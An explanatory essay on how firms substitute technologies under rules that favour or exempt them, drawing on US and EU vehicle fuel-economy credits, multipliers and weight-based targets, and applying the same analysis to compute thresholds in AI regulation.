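# How firms switch technologies when regulation favours or exempts particular ones: vehicle emissions credits and AI rules

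## What does it mean for a rule to favour or exempt a technology?

For years, US federal fuel-economy rules credited a car with far better mileage than it got on petrol if the carmaker fitted an engine that could also run on a blend of 85% ethanol. Carmakers got this credit even though most owners kept filling up with petrol.

A technology-specific rule is one whose duties or rewards depend on which technology a firm uses. A firm under such a rule may move its production, design or research towards the technology that gets the best treatment. This switching, which economists call substitution, may or may not serve the rule's purpose. The United States has regulated the fuel economy of car fleets under a 1975 statute, so researchers have half a century of carmakers' behaviour to study. Comparable rules for artificial intelligence are much newer. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*,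 a law-journal article, traces the first legal duty tied to the amount of computation behind a model to a US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked.

### Five forms of favour

UC Davis' *GHG/FE pathway*, a manual for governments drafting vehicle standards, covers most of the ways a rule can favour a technology. There are five main ones.

1. An outright exemption puts a product outside the rule. California's zero-emission sales rule covered cars and light trucks but left out most vehicles rated above 8,500 pounds fully loaded.
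2. A lenient class keeps the product inside the rule and asks less of it. For model year 2031, American regulators expect passenger cars to average 40.2 miles per gallon and light trucks 26.4, according to National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead* (2026).
3. A bonus credit or multiplier counts a favoured product for more than it is. Mexico lets a maker count one battery-electric car as 13.5 cars, for up to half of its target.
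4. An attribute-based target varies with some second feature of the product. In the European Union's formula for 2020 to 2024, each extra 100 kg of average weight raised a maker's allowance by 3.33 grams of CO2 per kilometre.
5. A required sales share tells firms how much of the favoured technology to sell. California multiplied a maker's production volume by a yearly percentage, and the result was the number of zero-emission vehicles it owed.

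One rule can use several of these at once. Mexico's combines multipliers with size-based targets and a separate class for light trucks.

A multiplier counts a favoured car more than once when the regulator calculates a maker's average emissions. Suppose a maker sells nine petrol cars that emit 110 grams per kilometre and one electric car that counts as zero. Its true average is 99 grams, which is above a limit of 95. If the regulator counts the electric car twice, the same 990 grams are divided by eleven cars instead of ten. The average falls to 90, and the maker passes with the same ten cars. The European Union used a multiplier of two in 2020 and reduced it to one by 2023.

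A rule that favours or exempts a technology is usually contrasted with a technology-neutral rule, which sets a target, such as grams of CO2 per kilometre, and lets the firm choose how to meet it. Under the neutral rule, a lighter body and a better gearbox earn the same reward if they cut emissions by the same amount.

In practice neutrality is a matter of degree, because regulators have to decide what to measure. American regulators measure fuel economy in a laboratory test with the headlights off, so carmakers gained nothing under the rules by fitting more efficient lights. Regulators responded by offering "off-cycle" credits for savings the test missed. By 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved credits in advance for 13 areas of technology, according to the National Academies' *Assessment of Technologies for Improving Light-Duty Vehicle Fuel Economy* (2021). The attempt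 to correct a neutral measure had therefore produced a list of named technologies. The Academies also doubted that regulators could verify the savings, some of which depend on how drivers behave. For example, a cooled seat saves fuel only if its occupant turns down the air conditioning.

Electric cars raise a larger version of the same problem. A standard that measures only tailpipe emissions counts every electric car as having zero emissions. UC Davis gives the example of two all-electric fleets, one efficient and one wasteful, that both face a target of 150 grams per mile. Both beat it by 150 grams and earn identical credits, although the wasteful fleet causes more emissions at the power station. The American fuel-economy programme did count electricity, converting it to an equivalent amount of petrol, but as of 2021 it counted only 15% of that amount. According to the National Academies,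 officials took the 15% figure from the incentive for 85% ethanol, the only fuel for which it has a physical meaning.

### How a fleet average works

Most of these standards apply to a maker's whole fleet rather than to each car. The regulator calculates the sales-weighted average emissions or fuel use of all the new vehicles a maker sells in a year and compares it with the maker's target. A maker can sell models that use a lot of fuel as long as more efficient ones offset them. Where the target depends on vehicle size or weight, each maker has its own, based on the vehicles it sold, so a shift towards bigger cars changes both its average and its target.

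American law states a maker's average in miles per gallon but calculates it from the fuel burned per mile. If a maker sells 50,000 cars at 20 miles per gallon and 50,000 at 40, the two halves of its fleet burn 0.05 and 0.025 gallons a mile. The mean is 0.0375, so the fleet averages 26.7 miles per gallon rather than 30. If the maker's target was 26.2, it has beaten the standard by half a mile per gallon. Credits equal that margin times ten, times the number of vehicles, so the maker earns 500,000 credits.

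Under American rules, a carmaker with emissions credits can save them for up to five years to cover a future shortfall, use them to cover a shortfall up to three years old, move some of them between its car and truck fleets, or sell them to a competitor. The European Union has no credit market as such, but it lets carmakers form a pool, which regulators treat as a single company. Presumably the makers that fall short pay the ones that don't.

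The argument for this flexibility is that it lowers costs. If one firm can save a gallon of fuel more cheaply than another, it can save more and sell the surplus, which achieves the same total for less money. But a few firms have dominated the market. Under the EPA's parallel greenhouse-gas standard, Tesla and Honda earned 91% of the credits for 2018, and Fiat Chrysler made 71% of the purchases, according to the National Academies. A credit also doesn't always represent the same amount of fuel. In an example from UC Davis, a maker of small cars improves from 35 to 35.1 miles per gallon, a gain of 0.29%, and sells the credit to a maker of large cars that has slipped from 27 to 26.9, a loss of 0.37%. The credits balance, but overall efficiency falls unless the regulator applies a correction, as the American programme did for trades between cars and trucks.

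A carmaker has little reason to pay more for a credit than the fine it would otherwise face, so the American market for fuel-economy credits is fading now that Congress has cut the fine for missing the standard to $0. A new rule, in force since 30 November 2026, also bars carmakers from trading credits they earn from model year 2028 onwards, though they can still use earlier credits for up to five model years. AutoSpies' *It's Official* (2026) reports that a California-led coalition of states, counties and cities has sued to overturn the rule. Nearly everything researchers know about how carmakers respond to credits therefore comes from the period when missing the standard still carried a fine.

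### Four responses that look alike

When a standard tightens and an industry's compliance figures improve, the figures alone don't tell you what the firms did.

Firms may have improved the product in the way the rule was meant to encourage. For example, the same family car burns less fuel with a more efficient engine. Legislators usually have this kind of improvement in mind.

Firms may have switched technologies. When a carmaker sells more electric cars, or more vehicles in the lenient class, its position against the standard improves because its sales mix has changed. Switching can fulfil the rule's purpose or defeat it. It is hard to prove from trends. UC Davis describes the growing weight of American vehicles since the 1980s as a consequence of size-based targets and separate truck standards. But size-based targets arrived only in 2008 for light trucks and 2012 for cars, so they can't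 explain the first two decades of that growth. The separate truck class could have contributed throughout, and so could buyers who wanted bigger vehicles.

A third possibility is relabelling, where the product stays the same and only its legal description changes. The UC Davis manual warns of makers registering new cars as used in countries whose standards cover only new cars. The line between relabelling and switching isn't sharp. According to Financial Express' *US eases fuel economy rules*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets American fuel-economy standards, said that its own earlier vehicle classes gave makers a reason to alter designs so that a vehicle would qualify as a light truck. Such an alteration physically changes the vehicle, but its owners may use it just as they would have used the earlier design. The summary of NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable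 Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) blames "regulatory distortions" for design decisions that neither suited the market nor delivered consistent gains in fuel economy. The agency was justifying a large cut in the standards, so the statement is better evidence of what regulators now believe than of what carmakers did.

Finally, a firm may break the law. Hyundai and Kia paid a $100 million penalty in 2014 for violating the Clean Air Act; officials put the excess emissions from their 2012 and 2013 models at 4.75 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Whether missing a standard breaks the law depends on how the rule is written. A maker that missed the EPA's greenhouse-gas standard violated the Act, but one that missed the fuel-economy standard could pay a set fee per vehicle, which the National Academies list as a way to comply.

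The ethanol engines count as switching, because the makers did build them and reported them truthfully, even though the engines didn't save much petrol. A firm that buys credits may have done none of these four things itself, so the effect of its payment depends on what the seller did.

### How developers make an AI model, and why laws count computation

AI rules raise the same questions about a product that is harder to picture. The model behind a modern chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. In pre-training, the developer runs huge amounts of text or other data through that structure and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Pre-training gives the model broad knowledge and traditionally takes most of the training budget.

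Several cheaper stages can follow pre-training. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular task or style. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or automatic checks score them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives it some of the larger model's ability without a pre-training run of the same size.

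Inference is the process of running a request through the finished model's parameters to produce an answer. One request takes very little computation compared with training, but a popular service answers so many that the total can exceed the computation used in training by several orders of magnitude. A developer can also let the model use more computation on a single request by working through intermediate steps before it answers, which often improves the answer.

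Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to build a model, while a chip's speed is the number it can perform per second. The difference matters because export controls have limited the performance of chips, while laws on models set thresholds for the total. Heim and Koessler (2024) illustrate the scale in *Training Compute Thresholds* with the Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 per week. About a thousand of these chips would have to run at full speed for a year to reach 10^25, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

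Rules count operations as a proxy for what a model can do, mainly because of empirical regularities known as scaling laws. As developers use more computation, data and parameters, the model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve, and lower error tends to go with greater ability. The link between error and ability is looser than the link between computation and error. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and performance rose well above chance only at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think jumps like this are mostly an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, but either way a regulator can't use the error curve to predict when particular abilities will appear.

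The other reasons are practical. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, that the calculation takes little work, and that an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets. High compute is also expensive, so a threshold spares small companies and universities. The alternatives are available only later, because nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists or count its users before release. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and advise against using it to determine which safety measures a developer must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes a similar view, arguing that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk and that training compute is an even less direct one.

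*Training Compute Thresholds* argues that a compute threshold is hard to get around, which is its most important claim for switching. A developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, which is less worrying, so the avoidance does little harm. This is a good argument as long as models gain most of their capability from pre-training. Heim and Koessler knew of other ways to improve them, and cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning usually adds only around 1% to the operations counted. Better algorithms also make a fixed threshold less effective. The law-journal article cites research estimating that, for language models, algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, after three years, a training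 run just under the threshold would achieve what had once taken sixteen times as much compute.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including using more computation when the model is run, although larger pre-training runs still help. This weakens the case that avoiding a threshold is harmless, because a developer can now limit pre-training and recover at least some of the lost capability through these other techniques. Partly because of such changes, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called thresholds imperfect but often necessary and urged legislators to be ready to replace the metric as well as the threshold's value.

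In the terms used for cars, a compute threshold is an exemption, because the extra duties don't apply below it. A developer would be switching if it kept pre-training below the threshold and put the savings into reinforcement learning or inference. It would be relabelling if it recorded a single large training run as two smaller ones, and breaking the law if it reported a false total. A developer that fell below the threshold because it found a more efficient algorithm for ordinary commercial reasons would not be responding to the rule, though its model might look the same from outside.

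## When does switching technologies pay better than meeting the rule's aim?

Suppose a carmaker must cut its fleet's average emissions by 10 grams of CO2 per kilometre. It can fit better engines, lower the price of its small cars to sell more of them, build more of whatever technology the rule favours, or buy credits from a competitor. Each gram counts the same however the carmaker gets it, so the carmaker looks for the cheapest combination of these options.

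Each further engine improvement costs a maker more than the last, because it makes the cheapest ones first. If a rule requires a cut of ten grams, and the first gram costs €10 per car, the second €20, and so on up to €100 for the tenth, then meeting the rule through engines alone costs €550 per car. If the maker can also earn credit from a favoured technology at €40 per gram, it will improve its engines by only four grams, because the fifth would cost €50, and get the other six from the favoured technology. This lowers its cost to €340 per car, but also reduces its engine improvement from ten grams to four. If the favoured technology costs only €20 per gram, the maker stops after two grams of engine improvement.

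In general, a firm uses each route to compliance until the last unit of credit costs the same by every route. If the costs differed, it could save money by shifting some effort from the more expensive route to the cheaper one. A cheap favoured route therefore replaces the most expensive improvements the firm would otherwise have made. This is a loss only if the grams credited to the favoured technology don't reflect real cuts in emissions. In that case, six of the ten grams are never cut. Otherwise, the maker achieves the same reduction for €210 less per car.

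Economists can also use the cost of a loophole to estimate the cost of meeting the rule's aim. Carmakers don't publish what they spend to improve fuel economy, but outsiders can observe the cost of making a car run on ethanol as well as petrol. Anderson and Sallee (2011), in *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation*, reasoned that if carmakers were balancing the marginal costs of the two routes, the cost of earning the ethanol credit would reveal the cost of real improvement. They estimated that tightening the American standard by one mile per gallon would have cost carmakers $9 to $27 per vehicle. In an earlier draft, Anderson and Sallee (2009) compared a similar estimate with the fine for missing the standard, then $55 per vehicle for each mile per gallon, which should be the upper limit on the cost of compliance.

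The inference works only for a firm that is still choosing between the routes. Once a firm has used all the credit a loophole allows, it has to get its next gram another way, which may cost much more. Jacobsen, in a study of the same standards, points to an awkward fact in Anderson and Sallee's evidence, that firms didn't fully use the loophole even though it was very cheap. This could be because real improvement was about as cheap at the margin, as the theory implies, so the makers had no reason to use more of the loophole. It could also be because they weren't minimising their costs as carefully as the theory assumes, in which case the $9 to $27 estimate is shaky.

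### What a multiplier does to the rest of the fleet

Suppose a carmaker sells 100 petrol cars, and a rule limits their average emissions to 200 grams per kilometre. The fleet's emissions may then add up to 20,000 grams per kilometre. If the maker replaces ten of the cars with electric ones, which the regulator counts as zero, the fleet's limit is still 20,000, so the 90 remaining petrol cars may average 222 grams. If they do, the electric cars haven't reduced the fleet's emissions.

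If the regulator counts each electric car twice, it divides the fleet's total emissions by 110 cars instead of 100. That total may then reach 22,000 grams, and the petrol cars may average 244 grams.

| Fleet | Cars in the regulator's average | Permitted sum over the fleet (g/km) | Permitted average for petrol cars (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 petrol | 100 | 20,000 | 200 |
| 90 petrol, 10 electric counted once | 100 | 20,000 | 222 |
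| 90 petrol, 10 electric counted twice | 110 | 22,000 | 244 |

The same arithmetic works for any fleet. If L is the limit, N the number of cars, E the number of favoured cars, e the emissions of each favoured car and m the multiplier, then

permitted sum = L × N + (m − 1) × E × (L − e).

With a multiplier of one, the second term is zero, and selling more of the favoured cars does not change the permitted sum. With a larger multiplier, the extra allowance depends on how far the favoured car is below the limit. If each is counted twice, an electric car adds 200 grams per kilometre to what the fleet may emit, and a natural-gas car that emits 150 grams adds 50.

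Counting an electric car's emissions as zero also favours it, even without a multiplier. If power stations emit 80 grams for every kilometre an electric car drives, the true sum in the middle row is 20,800. A regulator who counted those emissions would hold the petrol cars to 213 grams instead of 222. The American rule of 2020 favoured technologies in both ways, according to the ICCT (2021), a research organisation that studies transport emissions. It extended the zero rating for battery-electric cars through model year 2026, whereas the original rule would have phased in the emissions from generating electricity, and it added a multiplier of two for natural-gas vehicles.

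The example assumes that the standard binds, that total sales stay at 100 and that makers don't trade credits. Suppose the standard doesn't bind, because petrol is expensive and the maker's petrol cars would have averaged 180 grams anyway. Replacing ten of them with electric cars then cuts the sum from 18,000 to 16,200, whatever the multiplier.

Assuming fixed sales is a simplification. A fleet average gives a maker reason to discount cars that emit less than the limit and charge more for cars that emit more, so total sales could rise or fall. Standards also affect how far people drive and how long they keep old cars. *Estimating the Costs and Benefits of Fuel-Economy Standards* models these effects together and finds that a government proposal to relax fuel-economy standards would have enlarged the vehicle fleet over time.

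Trading changes who uses the extra allowance. A maker with 2,000 grams to spare can sell them to a competitor, and the industry's permitted total rises by the same amount.

Jenn, Azevedo and Michalek (2016), in *Alternative Fuel Vehicle Adoption Increases Fleet Gasoline Consumption and Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, made this kind of calculation for the American rules covering 2012 to 2025. They found that each sale of an alternative-fuel vehicle in place of a conventional one raised the fleet's emissions by 0 to 60 tonnes of CO2, depending on the type of vehicle and the year. By comparison, the extra 200 grams per kilometre from one double-counted car comes to 40 tonnes if the cars that use the allowance each last 200,000 km. Using official sales projections, they estimated a total increase of 30 to 70 million tonnes over the vehicles' lifetimes, with the largest share coming from older credits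 for ethanol-capable cars. They add that the true effects may be 30 to 40% larger, because laboratory tests overstate a car's efficiency.

These figures combine the rules' formulas with forecasts, so they show what the rules permitted but are weaker evidence of what carmakers did. In *Federal policy reverses benefits of alternative fuel vehicles* (Moore, 2016), Azevedo says that, by the same logic, a state subsidy for electric cars, or a driver who buys one to save petrol, may just allow someone else to buy a less efficient car while the federal standard binds. Michalek says in the same article that encouraging these vehicles might still be worthwhile if early sales lead to many more after 2025.

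A multiplier can even reduce sales of the technology it favours. Say the maker's petrol cars average 240 grams against the limit of 200, and it would rather not change them. To comply, it needs 17 electric cars in every 100 with single counting, but only ten with double counting.

Gillingham (2021), in *Designing Fuel-Economy Standards in Light of Electric Vehicles*, concludes from an analytical model and simulations that both a multiplier and a zero rating for upstream emissions can lower the market share of electric cars, because they weaken the standard. A multiplier also makes each electric car more valuable to the maker, which encourages sales, so the share does not always fall. Iaconangelo and Clark (2021), in *Biden car rules may backfire on EVs*, report that Gillingham thought multipliers may once have been a good idea, when carmakers would otherwise have ignored electric cars. Once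 electric cars can compete on cost, he expects makers to sell just enough of them to relieve the pressure on the rest of the fleet.

The European Commission has nevertheless proposed bringing back multipliers for small electric cars made in the EU. Slides from the Council of the EU show that these "super credits" would run until 2034. The plan was still under negotiation in May 2026, and Salini's (2026) draft amendments for the European Parliament would change the passage that justifies the credits.

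### When the limit loosens with weight

Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, set out the economics of attribute-based standards. They write e for the thing the regulator wants to change, here fuel economy, and a for the second feature, here weight. A car complies if

e ≥ σ(a) + κ,

where κ sets the overall strictness and σ(a) makes the requirement depend on weight. In the fuel-economy standards they discuss, σ slopes downwards, so heavier cars may use more fuel.

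Without the rule, in a competitive market, makers would add weight until another kilogram was worth exactly as much to the buyer as it cost to produce. Under the rule, another kilogram also loosens the fuel-economy requirement. How much it loosens is the slope, σ′(a). Each unit of loosening has a value to the maker, λ, which is the amount it would pay to have the standard one unit weaker. The maker therefore keeps going until

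value of another kilogram − its cost = λ × σ′(a).

Because the slope is negative, the right-hand side is negative, so the maker adds some weight that costs more than buyers think it's worth. The gap works like a subsidy to weight, equal to the value of compliance times the steepness of the limit. The maker receives this subsidy as an easier target instead of cash.

The arithmetic is the same for a limit on emissions, except that the limit rises as it loosens. The EU formerly allowed 3.33 grams more for each extra 100 kg. If a gram is worth €50 per car to the maker, the subsidy is about €167 per 100 kg. The extra weight also makes the car burn more fuel. If 100 kg adds 5 grams of emissions, the higher limit offsets two-thirds of the increase. The maker still has no reason to add useless weight, but it loses most of the reward for making the car lighter. Removing 100 kg would cut emissions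 by 5 grams and the allowance by 3.33, for a net gain of only 1.67 grams.

European regulators have since reversed the slope, so a heavier fleet now gets a slightly stricter target. In the Council's slides, the target line for 2030 falls by 0.0076 grams for each kilogram, so an extra 100 kg lowers a maker's target by 0.76 grams. Regulators presumably made the change because batteries are heavy, and the makers with the heaviest fleets are no longer reliably the ones with the highest tailpipe emissions.

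The cost of a distortion like this rises faster than the subsidy that causes it. Suppose a subsidy of €1 per kilogram makes cars 30 kg heavier. The first of those kilograms is almost worth its cost and the last costs €1 more than it's worth, so the waste averages 50 cents per kilogram, or €15 per car. If the subsidy doubles, the cars gain 60 kg and the waste averages €1 per kilogram, or €60 per car. According to Ito and Sallee, the loss is approximately proportional to the square of the subsidy and to how readily makers change the feature. The calculation leaves out the extra danger that heavy cars pose to other road users.

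Regulators have a reason to accept some of this waste. Under a flat standard, a large saloon such as the Honda Accord would have to improve far more than a small car such as the Volkswagen Jetta, and cutting its last gram of emissions would cost much more. A limit that varies with size makes these costs more equal. But credit trading also does this, and Ito and Sallee show that with a working credit market, the best limit does not vary with size at all. Without trading, the limit should vary somewhat with size, though less than would fully equalise costs.

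They report that regulators in the United States and Japan chose their slopes by fitting a line through the cars already on sale. That method would be best only if makers couldn't change the size or weight of their cars. But efficiency may not have been the main aim. Some people argue that the American slope was meant to help Detroit's carmakers, and the European one is said to have favoured German makers. In that case, regulators would have accepted the distortion in order to help those makers.

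In the model, the usual remedy of tightening a weak standard raises the subsidy to weight along with the reward for fuel economy, because it makes compliance more valuable. Ito and Sallee find that regulators who can't change the slope should generally reward fuel economy by less than the damage it prevents, because makers respond partly by adding weight. If makers respond only by adding weight, the best reward is zero.

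### When the limit moves in steps

Some standards change in steps. Japanese fuel-economy targets dropped at set weights, so adding weight to a car earned it an easier target only if the car reached the next threshold. Economists call such a threshold a notch. A firm moves its product across a notch if doing so costs less than the better treatment is worth to it.

For example, suppose an emissions limit loosens by 10 grams at 1,400 kg, and each gram is worth €50 to the maker. Reaching 1,400 kg is then worth €500 per car. If each added kilogram costs €5 in materials, extra fuel use and lost appeal to buyers, the maker will add up to 100 kg to get there. It will add 80 kg to a 1,320 kg car, which costs €400, but not 120 kg to a 1,280 kg car, which would cost €600. The rule gives it no reason to go past 1,400 kg, since the next kilogram costs €5 and earns nothing. The model therefore predicts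 few cars just below the threshold and a cluster right at it. Ito and Sallee (2018) used this kind of clustering to show that vehicle weight in Japan had risen in response to regulation.

A slope gives every maker a small, constant incentive, while a step creates a large incentive for products near the edge and none for most others. If the jump in this example were 20 grams instead of 10, makers would move cars across the edge from as far as 200 kg away.

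The same condition applies at the boundary of an exempt class or a tax band. Crossing the boundary can require a redesign or only paperwork, and when paperwork is enough, nearly every product that could plausibly qualify will cross. Makers can also target the boundary very precisely. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that American carmakers adjusted fuel-economy ratings so that their cars just qualified for better treatment under the Gas Guzzler Tax, which falls on inefficient cars, and on mandatory fuel-economy labels.

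### What makes switching large or small

All these calculations depend on the value of compliance, which is zero if the standard doesn't bind. A standard may not bind because high petrol prices lead buyers to choose more efficient cars than it requires, or because the penalty for missing it is weak. The American fine for missing the fuel-economy standard is now $0, so even generous treatment of a technology under that standard is worth very little to a carmaker.

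Switching also depends on how closely the favoured technology can replace the ordinary one. A car that can also run on ethanol is almost a perfect substitute for the petrol-only version, because its owner can keep buying petrol. Electric cars need batteries and charging points, so a maker's costs are likely to rise as it tries to sell more of these cars. In the first example, the favoured route cost a steady €40 per gram and supplied six of the ten grams. If the cost had started at €40 and risen by €10 with each gram, the favoured route would have supplied only three or four.

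The measured feature must also be cheap to change. If firms cannot alter it, the rule produces no distortion, however steep the limit. American regulators base their targets on a car's footprint, the area between its wheels. Ito and Sallee cite an engineering and economic model by Whitefoot and Skerlos that predicts larger footprints would be a major part of carmakers' response to tighter standards, even though footprint seems harder to change than weight. A feature that seems fixed this year may be easy to change when the carmaker next redesigns the car.

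Makers also have to guess how long a rule will last. Say a battery factory costs €1 billion and would save its owner €200 million a year in compliance costs. If the rule is sure to last ten years, the factory saves €2 billion. If the rule has a one-in-five chance of disappearing each year after the first, the expected saving over those ten years is about €890 million, and the factory isn't worth building.

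European carmakers have good reason to make this calculation. The EU has already softened its 2025 targets by judging makers on their average over 2025 to 2027 instead of on each year separately, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *CO2 emissions in cars*. The Commission has also proposed cutting the required reduction for 2035 from 100% to 90%, according to a European Parliament summary. Uncertainty about the targets discourages large investments, both in the favoured technology and in real improvement. It has less effect on quick, reversible steps, such as buying credits or adjusting a design to qualify for a lenient class.

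Finally, the payoff from switching depends on how much buyers will pay for the favoured product. If an electric car costs €3,000 more to make than a petrol car and buyers will pay the same for either, the maker earns €3,000 less on each electric car it sells. Under the 200-gram limit, that sale frees 200 grams of allowance for the maker's other cars, at €15 a gram. With double counting, it frees 400 grams, at €7.50 a gram. As buyers become willing to pay more for electric cars, the €3,000 gap shrinks towards zero. At that point the maker would have sold the car anyway, and double counting still gives it the extra allowance.

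### When the regulator measures the harm itself

Switching technologies helps achieve the rule's aim at the lowest cost if the regulator measures the harm directly and charges the right price for it. If carmakers had to pay for every gram of CO2 their cars actually emitted, they might switch to electric motors, smaller cars or lighter materials. The regulator wouldn't need to care which, because any change that cut a maker's bill would also cut emissions. In Ito and Sallee's model, a flat standard with credit trading also aligns makers' savings with the rule's aim when the credit price equals the value of the damage avoided.

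Switching does damage when it improves the regulator's measure without a matching reduction in harm. If ten electric cars are each counted twice, the official average is 200 grams, but the true average is 220, even if electricity is treated as clean. If the limit loosens with weight, a maker can get closer to meeting it by making heavier cars, without reducing emissions. In both cases the firm is responding sensibly to a measure that doesn't accurately track emissions.

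Vehicle standards are never a perfect measure of damage, even without multipliers or weight adjustments, because regulators test emissions per kilometre and the damage depends on total emissions. Cars that use less fuel are cheaper to drive, so their owners may drive further. Heavier vehicles also tend to last longer, so two models with the same rating can burn quite different amounts of fuel over their lives. Ito and Sallee note that a tax on petrol would target emissions more directly.

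## What did US carmakers do with bonus credits?

The American credit for ethanol came from the Alternative Motor Fuels Act of 1988. Congress wanted carmakers to build vehicles that could run on fuels other than petrol, and they responded mainly with flexible-fuel vehicles. These are ordinary cars and trucks whose modified fuel systems let them burn petrol, E85 (the blend of 85% ethanol and 15% petrol) or any mixture of the two.

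### The ethanol credit

Congress counted each gallon of alternative fuel as only 0.15 gallons. The judges in the Eighth Circuit's *State of Iowa v. Chris Wright* (2025), a federal appeals court decision about electric cars, trace that figure to the 15% of petrol in the blend. For a vehicle that could use either fuel, the law assumed that the owner would drive half the miles on each. If G is the vehicle's miles per gallon on petrol and A its miles per gallon on E85, its official rating was

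1 ÷ (0.5/G + 0.5 × 0.15/A).

For example, a pickup that got 20 miles per gallon on petrol and 15 on E85, which holds less energy per gallon, was rated at 33.3. That rating would have fairly reflected the petrol it used if its owner had driven half the miles on E85, but an owner who never bought E85 got 20 miles per gallon.

Most owners were much closer to the second case. About 20 million flexible-fuel vehicles were on American roads by the early 2020s, but few filling stations sold E85, and it made up less than 1% of the motor fuel Americans bought.

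Congress capped the credit's effect on a maker's fleet average at 1.2 miles per gallon. From model year 2015 the cap fell by 0.2 a year, and the credit ended after 2019. A maker could reach the cap with relatively few of these vehicles. For example, if its trucks truly averaged 22 miles per gallon and about 12% of them were flexible-fuel pickups like the one above, its official average would be 23.2. The trucks would burn about 5% more petrol per mile than if they really averaged 23.2.

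Anderson and Sallee used the visible cost of this credit to estimate the cost of the standard. Suppose the modified parts cost $150 per vehicle and buyers won't pay extra for them. To raise its official average from 22 to 23, the maker has to fit the parts to about one truck in ten, which costs an average of $15 per truck across the fleet. If the maker weighs this cost against that of real improvements, and still has room under the cap, raising the average by the same amount through further real improvements should also cost about $15 per truck.

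Anderson and Sallee's estimate of $9 to $27 per vehicle is based on this reasoning. Their 2009 draft put the figure at $8 to $28 in lost profit for domestic makers. There, they set out conditions under which the cost of the credit depends only on a few easily available numbers, and found that the major American makers met those conditions in the years just before the study. They also noted that their estimates were far lower than other recent ones, which came from more complicated methods.

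Makers left some of this cheap credit unused, which weakens the argument. Jacobsen (2012), in *Evaluating U.S. Fuel Economy Standards*, suggests that the standard may have been almost non-binding in those years because petrol was expensive and buyers wanted efficient cars anyway. He adds in a footnote that internal problems, such as managers whose interests differed from the firm's, could also explain the unused credit.

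The explanations affect how we should read the estimate. If the standard hardly constrained the makers, $9 to $27 is about right for those years but is a poor guide to years when petrol is cheap. Jacobsen's own data come mostly from 1997 to 2001, when petrol was cheap, and he finds that the standard substantially changed what firms did. If the problem was internal to the firms, a maker may have been spending $50 on a real improvement while ignoring a credit that cost $15, and the estimate is only a lower bound. Jacobsen raises these possibilities in passing and doesn't test them. The assumption that makers fully optimised is therefore unproven, although they clearly responded to the credit.

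Jacobsen's model also suggests that some firms might spend more than the $55 fine to comply. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler met the standard without paying fines, and he argues that they had other reasons to avoid a violation, such as lawsuits, bad publicity and lost political influence.

The estimate gives the cost of raising the standards of the time by one mile per gallon, so multiplying it would not reliably give the cost of a large change. American cars and light trucks averaged 27.0 miles per gallon in 2008, and regulators then required 34.1 by 2016. Makers could not have covered that increase with a credit capped at 1.2 miles per gallon.

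### Electric cars under the 2012 to 2025 standards

Along with the tighter standards, regulators introduced new incentives for electric cars and extended credit for ethanol vehicles until 2016. They counted electric cars as having zero emissions and later added a multiplier, which counted each one as more than one car. Azevedo says in Moore's article that the extra emissions each electric car allowed peaked in 2017, when the incentives were largest.

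Jenn and colleagues calculated in 2016 that a single sale could allow up to 60 tonnes of extra CO2, equivalent to 7,000 gallons of petrol. A car that gets 30 miles per gallon burns about 6,700 gallons in 200,000 miles, so in the worst case one sale permitted as much extra petrol as an ordinary car uses in its lifetime. The total for all vehicles sold from 2012 to 2025 came to 3 to 8 billion gallons.

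These figures are calculations of what the rules permitted, not measured emissions. A carmaker that let its credits expire, for example, would have added less to emissions than calculated.

The zero rating is also hard to judge because its accuracy depends on how the government regulates power stations. An article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, describes three cases. If a binding cap fixes total emissions from electricity, charging another car adds nothing to them, so zero is correct. Without such a policy, a power station burns more fuel to charge the car, and the zero rating leaves out those emissions. A rule requiring a minimum share of renewable power falls in between, because some of the new capacity built to meet the extra demand has to be renewable.

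California and some other states also required makers to sell a certain number of zero-emission cars, and those cars counted towards the federal average too. In the earlier example, a maker sells 100 cars, ten of them electric, under a limit of 200 grams per kilometre. With double counting, its fleet may emit a total of 22,000 grams per kilometre. If a state mandate makes it sell 15 electric cars instead, the permitted total rises to 23,000. With single counting, the total would be 20,000 in both cases. Under double counting, the mandate therefore puts five more electric cars on the road but also allows the maker's other cars to emit more in total.

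Jenn, Azevedo and Michalek (2019), in *Alternative-fuel-vehicle policy interactions increase U.S. greenhouse gas emissions*, estimated the size of this effect. They compared a federal standard without incentives to the same standard with the federal incentives, with the state mandates, and with both. Under fairly general conditions, the combination produced higher emissions than either policy alone. They estimated the increase at around 100 million tons of CO2 for passenger cars sold from 2012 to 2025. This figure, another estimate calculated from the rules, isn't directly comparable with the 2016 total because it uses different sales projections and includes life-cycle emissions.

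Regulators argue that such a temporary loss can be justified if it leads to a faster change of technology. The Department of Energy argued this in 2024 when defending a separate bonus for electric cars under the fuel-economy standard. According to the Eighth Circuit, the department expected the bonus to encourage carmakers to invest in electric cars in the near term and so speed up their adoption.

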